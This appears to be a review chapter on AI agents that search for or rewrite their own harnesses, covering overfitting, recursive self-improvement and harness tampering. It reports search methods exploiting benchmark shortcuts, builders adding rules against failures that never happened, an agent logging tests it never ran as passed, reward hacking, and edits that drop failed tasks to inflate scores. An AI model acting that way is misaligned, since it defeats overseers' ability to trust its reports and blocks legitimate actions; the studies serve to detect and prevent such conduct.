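Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split a gain into parts by running two extra versions of the system. One is the starting harness $H_0$ with the same amount of computation as the finished harness $\hat H$, for example by taking a majority vote over ten answers. The other is the finished harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts switched off. If $S$ is the score on the tasks used for the search, then

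$$\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(H_0)}_{\text{total gain}}=\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scaled}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{test-time scaling}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scaled}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

They applied this to 25 combinations of search method, benchmark and target. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%. These shares depend partly on judgement, because an AI agent proposes which parts of the code are shortcuts and a person approves the list. For example, in the household game ALFWorld, the researchers count a rule to heat objects in the microwave as a shortcut, though it is also common knowledge.

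All three search methods clearly exploited a shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. Each method either instructed the target to choose it or made the choice in code. On new questions, a model with only 0.8 billion weights then got 53 out of 53 right when the option appeared and 22 out of 71 when it didn't.

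Testing on new questions from the same benchmark would therefore have made the harness look good. ALFWorld has the same problem. Like the programs that answered BigToM, the harness for the tiny model solved the tasks in code. It grew into 503 lines that never called the model, and it scored 100% on the games used in the search. The evolved harnesses were also nearly perfect on held-out games, including types of task that the researchers had kept out of the search.

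The remainder also needs careful interpretation because it includes any overfitting the audit missed. On SWE-bench Verified, two targets had a remainder of 100%, but their finished harnesses did worse than the starting ones on new bugs. Choosing the final harness by its score on validation tasks improved results on new tasks in 10 of 16 cases and worsened them in 6.

### Restricting the search

*RRSI* (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement; Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limits on the search make its results carry over better to new tasks. Regularization is the machine-learning practice of penalising complexity so that a model fits less noise. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the target model and the builder. The search used 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, and the researchers tested the resulting harnesses on 40 other tasks from that benchmark and on three other benchmarks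 of office and professional work.

| Search | Development tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on accepting edits only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Limits on proposing edits only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Both | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

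The unrestricted search scored highest on the tasks used during the search, but it gained only 0.6 points on other benchmarks and used 2.4 times as many tokens. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the versions scored almost the same, between 88.7 and 89.2. Four earlier methods showed the same pattern. Meta-Harness had the highest development score, 93.0, but gained 0.9 points on the other benchmarks, and two of the methods scored below the starting harness.

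The limits on proposals let a candidate combine three edits in the first rounds but only one by the last of 20 rounds. With fewer edits, a candidate has less room to fit the quirks of the development tasks, and it is easier to see which edit changed the score. The builder also gets a record of every edit tried and its effect. If the score has not risen by more than noise for three rounds, the system reserves one candidate for a part of the harness that the search has not yet touched.

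Before any test run, a model reads each candidate and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. The researchers measure noise by rerunning the unchanged harness. A candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than this margin, and it has to justify its cost:

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta S$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the relative increase in tokens, $\Delta S$ is the gain in score, and the two constants stay fixed during the search. In the coding version, seven extra successes in 178 attempts would justify up to 185% more tokens, so a candidate that used 130% more passed. A gain within the noise doesn't justify extra tokens, so the candidate has to qualify in another way, such as by saving tokens or adding a new kind of component. The system also asks the builder to delete parts of the harness that have brought no measured gain over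 the last few rounds. Shah and Kathrotia instead limited token use with a simple cap.

With both sets of limits, the harness gained 3.9 points on the other benchmarks. A separate search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score by 6.0 points there but by only 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, so even a restricted search loses much of its gain on a different benchmark. The finished office harness also used 55% more tokens than the starting one. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that extra computation produced part of the gain, but they did not give the starting harness the same extra tokens, so the size of that part is unknown.

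### Gains that did carry over

Other experiments found larger gains on new tasks. In *Raven* (2026), a search system called HarnessBank raised a 27-billion-parameter model's one-try score on held-out tasks from seven benchmarks, by as much as 15.4 points. Six of the seven gains were statistically significant. The exception was on SWE-bench Verified, which had only 26 test tasks. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.143 on development tasks and 0.133 on held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

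The 4B model gained mostly by finishing more runs. It delivered a result in 88% of runs, up from 59%, but its score rose by only 0.022 on the held-out tasks that it completed both with and without the harness. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* traces almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain to runs that had previously ended in an error or timeout. Fixing crashes doesn't explain all the gains, though, since more than half of GLM-5.3's came from runs that had ended in a wrong answer. A crash caused by the harness can happen on any task, so fixing it should help on almost all of them, unlike a rule fitted to one benchmark.

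Token savings can carry over too. Liu and colleagues kept EdgeBench out of their search for a more efficient harness, then moved the harness they found, unchanged, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Opus 5. Token use fell by 44.7% and the score by about 6%. Extra tries can't explain the saving, because each try uses tokens.

### Rules for failures that never happened

A search can also add rules whose value its score cannot measure. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed builders records of a simple board game and offered them four possible additions to the harness. One blocked a "special-rule violation", which in practice meant illegal castling, a chess move that could not occur in this game. Every move in the main records was legal and marked as legal, so the right response was to add nothing.

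When the records had no striking pattern, none of 60 runs added the rule. When some games happened to repeat a square, 15 of 60 runs added it, and the builders explained that repeated moves probably broke a rule. They seem to have taken this idea from chess, where repetition does matter. Other patterns, such as moves along a diagonal, never had this effect in 180 runs. The builders stopped adding the rule when the wording no longer presented the games as failures, and also when a sentence stated that the list of rules was complete. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate depends heavily on the builder.

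An acceptance gate based on scores gives no grounds for removing such a rule, because the score was already perfect and the rule doesn't change it. The researchers ran four rounds of a loop in which the builder could add rules but not delete them. When the gate accepted any edit that did no harm, 11 of 60 runs ended with the invented rule. When the gate required a higher score, on records with some real failures, the rule still got through in 2 of 60 runs because it was in the same batch as real repairs. When the gate required the builder to cite a real failure that the rule would prevent, the invented rule got through in no runs, and the gate still accepted the real repairs every time.

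RRSI's pruning would probably catch such a rule if it were added alone. If it were added with a useful edit, though, it would be assigned the same measured gain as that edit, as happens with all edits in a candidate. This is another reason to test edits one at a time. In this small game the rule was harmless apart from the added code, but in a working harness a rule against an imaginary failure could block a legitimate action.

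### What to look for in a claimed gain

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) provides much of a good protocol. The builder sees full traces from the development tasks, only a total score from the validation tasks, and nothing from the test tasks, which sit on a separate server. It may run the equivalent of four full passes over each of the development and validation sets. The benchmark scores the starting and finished harnesses three times each and treats differences smaller than the measured noise as unresolved. The 111 runs produced real but uneven gains. Claude Opus 5 closed up to 63% of the gap to a perfect score on questions about office documents, while GPT-5.6 Terra made no measurable difference on a web-research benchmark. The baselines are the deliberately simple starting harnesses and some existing ones, so the protocol still needs a comparison with retries.

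Anyone reading a claim that an AI has built a better harness can check for the following:

- The final tasks played no part in the search, and some come from a different benchmark.
- The starting harness had the same budget as the finished one, including tokens per task, number of tries and access to test results.
- The starting harness is one that people would actually use, so the gain is more than the repair of a bare or broken program.
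- The main score is for a single run without hidden test results, with scores for several tries given separately.
- The gain is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same harness, and the researchers repeated the search itself.
- Someone has read the finished code for shortcuts, and has run it with those removed and with no model inside.
- Each added rule prevents a failure that occurred, and removing the rule lowers the score.
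- The builder could not change the grading, which needs safeguards of its own.

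## What happens when a model builds its own harness?

A model that edits its own harness may become better at its tasks. If it also works inside the new harness while writing the next edit, it may become better at editing too. This possibility connects harness building to recursive self-improvement, the idea that a system could use its improved abilities to improve itself further. The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965.

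It helps to distinguish three loops. The harness loop improves the harness while the model's weights stay fixed. The improver loop improves the procedure that edits the harness. The training loop trains the next model on what the current one does in a better harness. A gain in one loop doesn't guarantee a gain in the others, and most of the evidence concerns the harness loop.

### Self-Harness: small edits from the model's own failures

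Zhang and colleagues started Self-Harness with a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. The model can edit only one settings file, which covers instructions, tools, final checks and limits on tool use.

In each round, the model attempts a set of development tasks. The system gives every failure three labels: why the grader rejected the result, how the model's behaviour contributed, and what general weakness that behaviour exposed. It groups two failures together only if all three labels match. For example, two runs may both time out, one because it waited for a long download and the other because it repeated a broken command, so they need different fixes.

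The same model then receives the groups, a record of behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier edits. It writes several different edits, each aimed at one weakness, and ignores groups that seem to reflect its own limits. The system tests each edit separately, usually with two attempts per task, on the development tasks and on a second set whose traces the model never sees. It merges the edits that pass the acceptance gate, which rejects any edit that lowers performance on either set. The system does not test the merged harness until the start of the next round.

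One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task required a script that extracts data from a file. With the starting harness, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ran into editing errors, kept changing the script, and finally deleted it. One of the model's later edits to the harness adds a message after a tool error, telling the model to create any missing file immediately. With that edit, the model recreated the script, fixed it and checked the output.

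The table shows pass rates on the tasks whose traces the model never saw.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

All nine scores rose, but some of the samples are small. The Terminal-Bench percentages come from 21 tasks with two attempts each, so the three models went from 17 to 26, 10 to 16 and 18 to 24 successes out of 42. GLM-5 gained one extra success in 66 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 66 extra successes in 180 attempts on AppWorld.

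Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that these tasks are also not an untouched final test, because the gate used their scores to decide which edits to keep. An edit that gets lucky on them is more likely to pass, which inflates the final score. This may explain part of MiniMax's result on Terminal-Bench, where the model gained 21 points on these tasks but only 7 on the ones whose failures it had read. The starting harness was also bare. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini likewise started from a plain prompt and raised its score from 48.8% to 68.1%.

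### Self-editing without a gate

The experiment in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* gave the model more freedom. The harness began as 49 lines of Python. In each of five iterations, the model attempted 60 new tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records of its attempts, and then rewrote any part of the harness while running on it. It could add up to 500 lines in the first iteration and 100 in the last. A new version replaced the old one if it ran and stayed within the line limit, whether or not it scored higher.

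The final scores come from tasks that played no part in the process. The table gives the average over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Starting harness | Commercial harness | Self-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 (Claude Code) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 (Codex) | 60.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 (Claude Code) | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 (Codex) | 37.2 |

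The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol built for itself matched the one OpenAI's engineers had built for the company's models. Its score is the average of three runs of the whole process, which scored 60.2, 60.7 and 61.0. GLM-5.3's harness matched Claude Code, although Anthropic designed Claude Code for a different family of models. GLM-5.3-Flash's gain could be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Luna performed worse after editing its own harness. In the first iteration, it added code that deletes old messages when the conversation gets long, protecting only the system prompt and the task description. Luna then lost information it needed, so its runs became longer. It mistook these long runs for useless repetition and, over the next three iterations, cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Each edit made the runs longer, which Luna took as a reason for the next edit. In tasks that involved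 talking to a user, the code also deleted the user's requests. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

In many other experiments, weaker target models gain more from a harness. The reverse happened here, probably because a weak model that builds its own harness is also a weak builder. The weakest model in Self-Harness still gained a lot, perhaps because the gate in Self-Harness would probably have rejected an edit like Luna's. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

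### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Researchers were trying to improve the improver well before harness engineering had a name. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a solution $s$ to some task, a function $u$ that scores solutions and a language model $L$, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score:

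$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

An improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code. To do this it needs a score for improvers, $\hat u$, which is the average score that solutions reach after the improver has worked on them. Each round then produces the next improver:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The task was to predict labels for strings of ten bits. Each label depends on a hidden subset of the bits, and some of the example labels are wrong. With GPT-4, performance on new instances rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods, such as keeping several good solutions at once or taking more risks early in the search. A small share of its edits also removed a restriction on how the code ran.

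The researchers then applied an improver from the fourth round, without further changes, to five problems it had never worked on. It beat the original improver on all five, so an improver can get better at improving solutions to unfamiliar problems. On 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

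The weaker GPT-3.5 improved by at least 3% in only 3 of its 25 runs, and its average performance fell. One cause was that some changes, such as replacing random lines, did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver itself. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that their method is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on coding tasks and keeps many variants, an idea borrowed from evolution.

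The system starts with one coding agent, which has a shell tool and a file-editing tool. In each iteration it picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The new agent attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the most promising agents attempt 200. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if its score fell.

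After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents learned to view files by line range, to replace exact strings instead of whole files, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best answer, which is a form of test-time scaling. The two comparison systems each lack one part of the search, but neither gives the starting agent the same extra attempts, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from extra computation.

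In one comparison system, the original agent made all the edits. Its scores rose early but soon levelled off, which suggests that agents in the full system became better editors as they improved. In the other, each agent could build only on the latest version, and one bad edit made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents, so a gate like the one in Self-Harness would have rejected them.

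The Polyglot run was not strictly self-building, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the harness code while o3-mini did the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still worked inside the evolving harness, so it could benefit from earlier improvements.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that vary the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that covers a version and its descendants, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a bug.

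### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coding agent is also better at editing itself, which is plausible for coding but not for a task such as judging research papers. The system also depends on a step, written by people, that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve next, and the agent cannot change this step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removes that fixed step by putting the code that does the task and the code that edits the agent into one program and letting the agent rewrite both parts. In the main experiments, the model's weights, the method for choosing parent agents and the tests stayed fixed.

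The table compares the self-building systems.

| System | What the model can edit | What stays fixed besides the weights | What each new version builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | One file of settings | The grouping of failures, the gate and the grading | The current harness and the edits that pass |
| Multi-task experiment | All of the harness's code | The interface that runs it, the grading and the limit on new lines | The latest version that runs |
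| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver | The scoring and the number of rounds | The latest improver |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | All of the coding agent's code | The choice of parents, the tests and the step that writes instructions | Any working version in the archive |
| Hyperagents | The code for the task and the code for editing | The choice of parents and the tests | Any working version in the archive |

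Over 80 iterations, Hyperagents raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers then ran 100 iterations on two other kinds of task: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. Each figure in the table is the median of five runs on new tasks.

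| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the editing code frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting score of zero on paper review is misleading because the agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so it scored zero regardless of its judgments. Part of the gain therefore came from fixing the format. Hyperagents did clearly better than the version with frozen editing code, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant. An editable improver can evidently save people the work of adapting the system to each new field, but the results don't show that it adapts the system better than people do.

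The most direct test of the improver loop moved agents to a new field, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The researchers froze the editing code and gave it 50 iterations to improve the task code. The median gain was 0.0 with the original editing code and 0.630 with editing code from the earlier runs on papers and robots. Moving only the editing code gave 0.620, while moving only the task code gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the editing code.

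The agents had added two features to the editing code. One recorded each generation's scores and calculated whether they were rising, and the other stored conclusions and plans. In one entry, the agent noted that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. Meta-Harness gives its builder the code, scores and traces of earlier candidates from the start. The improver may therefore have gained so much partly because it started without records that human designers already provide. The formatting problem also exaggerates the gap, because editing code scores zero if it never fixes the format, regardless of its other ideas.

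### Does a second round add to the first?

Gains can compound in a weak sense, where a later round adds to an earlier one without undoing it, or in a strong sense, where each round makes the next more productive. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested the weak sense in the harness loop. They compared three methods, Meta-Harness, GEPA, which edited only the prompt, and RELAI-VCL, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. They gave each 200 runs to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then added 10 new tasks, scored the agents on all 22, and gave each method another 200 runs on the larger set.

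| Method | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA fitted its prompt to the tasks it had seen. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly lessons about particular tasks, and after the first round the agent did worse on the new tasks than it had with no changes. Meta-Harness made a general repair that helped on the new tasks, but every candidate in its second round was worse than the existing agent, and its score fell. A rule to keep the old version unless a new one beat it would have prevented this. RELAI-VCL had the highest score at each stage, and the researchers conclude that gains compounded only when the search itself guarded against regressions.

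The three researchers work at RELAI, which makes the winning method. The sample is also small. Each agent attempted each of the 22 tasks twice, for 44 attempts, and RELAI-VCL finished with 34 successes to GEPA's 32. RELAI-VCL's first round added seven successes to the unmodified agent's 25 and its second round added two, which is compounding in the weak sense at most. Subtracting the results for the first 12 tasks leaves 20 attempts on new tasks. After one round, Meta-Harness succeeded in 14 of these and RELAI-VCL in 13, so the guard against regressions brought no visible advantage there.

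The multi-task experiment had a similar second stage. GPT-5.6 Sol spent two more iterations on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, and gained 10.4 points on the tasks that involve images. Its average on the five original benchmarks fell by 2.7 points. The largest drop, from 47 to 38 on the assistant benchmark GAIA2, came from a new rule that made one category of task impossible to complete. The system replayed 20 old tasks in each iteration as a safeguard, but the sample used for the edit that added this rule had no tasks from that category.

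Even a careful gate can let small losses accumulate. Wei, Guan and colleagues write the loss on an old group of tasks $s$ after round $k$ as $F_{s,k}$. If $\varepsilon_{s,u}$ is the largest loss that round $u$ may cause, then

$$F_{s,k} \;\le\; \sum_{u=s+1}^{k}\varepsilon_{s,u}$$

A gate that tolerates a loss of one point in each round therefore allows a loss of up to 20 points after 20 rounds.

They also work out how large a measured gain must be before a system can trust it. Suppose the system tests at most $K$ candidates in each of $T$ rounds, on $m$ fresh tasks per round, and wants at most a probability $\delta$ of ever accepting a harmful edit. It should accept a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds

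$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}$$

With four candidates, ten rounds, a 5% risk and 21 tasks, the threshold is 80 points. To trust a gain of 5 points, the system would need about 5,300 new tasks each round. The formula covers the worst case, so real systems could manage with fewer, but a self-improving system still needs many more tasks than these experiments used. It can't reuse old tasks, because the edits that have already passed were selected using them.

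### Does a better improver keep getting better?

Hyperagents also comes closest to testing whether improvements to the improver compound. The researchers let the whole system modify itself for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, starting once from agents that had already evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and once from the original agent. Starting from the evolved agents led to a score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 from the original agent, but the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

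The evolved improver had already reached 0.630 in the shorter experiment, after 50 iterations with its editing code frozen. Allowing it to edit itself and run four times as long added about 0.01. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each iteration closes a fraction $r$ of the distance between the current score $x_t$ and a ceiling $c$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + r\,(c - x_t)$$

If the score starts at zero and has a ceiling of 0.65, an improver with $r = 0.05$ reaches 0.60 after 50 iterations, and one with $r = 0.10$ reaches 0.65. After 200 iterations, both are at 0.65. A better improver gets the score to the ceiling in fewer iterations, but the final score depends on the ceiling.

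Scores in this experiment levelled off partly because of where the search began. When the researchers started from a grading program that people had designed, the system raised the score from 0.670 to 0.700, higher than it got from either of the other starting points.

The improver loop is also expensive. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* describes it as a search over a "blueprint" $\Lambda$, which contains the target's agent, its starting harness, the evaluator and the builder:

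$$\Lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\text{best score on task } t \text{ after } K \text{ rounds of harness revision under } \Lambda\big]$$

To score one blueprint, the system has to run a complete harness search on every training task. With 20 tasks and 10 rounds each, a single step of the improver loop takes 200 rounds of the harness loop. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

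### What fixed weights allow

Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that the Darwin Gödel Machine is inherently limited by its underlying model. A harness can get around some of a model's weaknesses with code, but a model that builds its own harness has to write that code itself. Such a harness can reliably repeat a solution that the model found only once, but it can't easily supply an idea that the model never has.

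*SIA*, which combines harness edits with training, reports that models' edits in earlier work mostly improved parsing, retries and the handling of tool calls, and rarely added reasoning about the subject itself. In the multi-task experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.5 points more with its own harness on five benchmarks it had not trained on. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, where the starting harness crashed on overlong search results and truncating them raised the score from 34 to 90. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance. Gains from such repairs are limited because each fault can be fixed only once.

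A weak model can still improve a lot before it reaches its limit. Wei, Guan and colleagues cite results on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks for HarnessOpt, a method that revises both a harness and a written skill. HarnessOpt raised GPT-5.4-nano from 29.9% to 77.6%, slightly above the 76.2% that GPT-5.5 had reached with an earlier method that revised only its skill. GPT-5.5 was still ahead when both models used HarnessOpt, which raised its score from 37.4% to 85.8%.

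Better weights can also make an existing harness more useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent scored 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no better than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the harness that had evolved around the 3.5 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.0%.

### Is this a route to recursive self-improvement?

The first argument in favour is that harnesses are made of code, so a model that gets better at coding should get better at editing its own harness, and models have improved quickly at coding. GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests that frontier models no longer need a stronger builder or a human designer to match a commercial harness. The stronger model in each family also gained more from building its own harness, so the gains could grow as models improve. The Hyperagents experiment shows that skill at making improvements can carry over from one field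 to another.

In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) expects harness engineering to develop towards AI that does its own research, but finds it hard to forecast how much recursive self-improvement will rely on harnesses. According to NeuronFeed's *Lilian Weng maps harness engineering as path to AI self improvement*, Weng also thinks that models will eventually absorb many harness improvements, though someone will still have to specify the goals and the context.

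The counterargument is that people still design the process. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) finds that self-improving agents mostly depend on fixed loops written by people, which limits how far they can scale and adapt. It argues that a truly self-improving agent would assess its own abilities, decide what to learn and how, and use the results to change the way it learns. Hyperagents meets part of this standard, because its agents rewrite their editing code and keep notes on what worked. But people chose the tasks and the tests, and the agents could not change either. Fixed tests also help, because without them nobody could tell whether a change was an improvement.

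The results so far fit the sceptical reading better. The harness loop produces gains that shrink as the easy repairs run out, and the improver loop has brought agents to a similar score faster. Neither has shown acceleration. But the experiments are short, with the longest running for 200 iterations, and most used models that are now well behind the frontier. The strongest self-built harness in these studies came from one of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, after only five iterations.

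Much depends on the training loop, because it could raise the limit on the model's performance. The closest evidence comes from harness annealing, which trains a model to work without its harness, but this covers only one step of the loop. The recordings came from a stronger model, and the trained model did not go on to build a harness. Tang and colleagues found that training a model inside an improving harness left it no more capable without the harness.

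To test the full loop, researchers would have a model improve its own harness, train its successor on the resulting traces, and let the successor build the next harness. As a control, they would train another copy of the successor on the same number of traces from the original harness. If the successor's gain over the control grew with each generation, the loop would be compounding in the strong sense. If the gain shrank, the harness would be helping each new model reach its limits sooner without raising them much.

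## Can the scores of a self-changing harness be trusted?

A loop that improves its own harness uses a score to decide which edits to keep. The system runs each new version, grades its answers, records the results and compares them with earlier ones. In some systems, the model can rewrite part of the code that does this, so an edit can raise the recorded score without helping the target solve any more tasks. Such edits are called harness tampering, as are edits that break a rule of the process, for example by reading data that should be off limits.

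Suppose a harness solves 40 of 100 tasks. One proposed edit raises this to 45. Another leaves it at 40 but drops 20 failed tasks from the average, so the recorded score is 40 out of 80, or 50%. A loop that selects for the highest score keeps the second edit. This can happen unintentionally, for example through a bug in the handling of crashed runs. Shah and Kathrotia warn that searching for the highest validation score amplifies any shortcut that the test environment leaves open.

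An edit like this does more damage than cheating on one task, because later versions inherit it. In the example, every descendant has the faulty average. A version on another branch that solves 48 tasks now looks worse than one with the faulty average that solves 40, so the loop discards a real improvement. The builder also plans its next edits from the faulty records. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own account, reports a similar problem. The model wrote a log of tests it had never run, and later took the log as proof that its code had passed.

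Scores also seem to become less reliable as a search goes on. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents optimised GPU programs and algorithms against visible tests, and the researchers then scored the results on more realistic hidden tasks. In 73.8% of the GPU optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithmic ones, the visible score rose but the realistic one did not. The share of such cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as tampering. Prompting the agent to criticise its own work cut the share by 17 to 19 percentage points in some GPU runs, but it had no consistent effect on the algorithms and sometimes increased the share.

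### Two labels for each edit

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) labels each tampering edit with the part of the loop where the fault occurs and the obligation the edit violates. In the loop, execution runs a version of the harness, evaluation turns its outputs into scores, and selection decides which versions to keep. Recording stores the results, and propagation passes versions, notes or other context to later rounds.

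| Obligation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the set procedure for a calculation or decision |
| Authorization and access boundaries | The agent uses only the actions and data it has permission to use |
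| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files and settings keep their required contents |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result has the right version, run and source attached |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing when the system makes a judgement |

Dropping tasks, as in the example above, would be a failure of completeness in evaluation. Calculating a score correctly but storing a different one would be a failure of representational fidelity in recording.

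An auditor can assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the change. The labels don't depend on what the model was trying to do or on whether the edit raised the score. This makes them easier to check, but it also means that an accidental bug counts as tampering.

### How well models find planted edits

No verified labels exist for the edits that real systems make, so the researchers planted edits of their own. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol add between one and five pairs of edits to each. One edit in each pair violates a chosen obligation, while the other is in the same place and seems to serve the same purpose but violates nothing. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor can't identify the violation just by recognising the model's style.

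The researchers then ran two tests of about 1,800 samples each. In the first, the auditor sees the whole change and the original files, and judges whether particular lines are tampering. In the second, it has to find the tampering on its own. The table shows six of the auditors.

| Auditor | Correct when shown the lines | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the second test |
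|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Random guessing scored 49.6% on the first test, so Opus's 90.4% is a strong result. The GPT models might have had an advantage because a model from their own family wrote the edits, but Opus did at least as well. The small Qwen model found most of the tampering only because its training led it to flag nearly everything.

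The auditors were much worse at explaining what was wrong. On the first test, Opus named the right part of the loop for 47.6% of the tampering edits and the right obligation for 49.5%, and no auditor did much better. A missed edit counts as a wrong explanation, but Opus missed too few for that to matter much. Reviewers should therefore rely more on its flags than on the reasons it gives.

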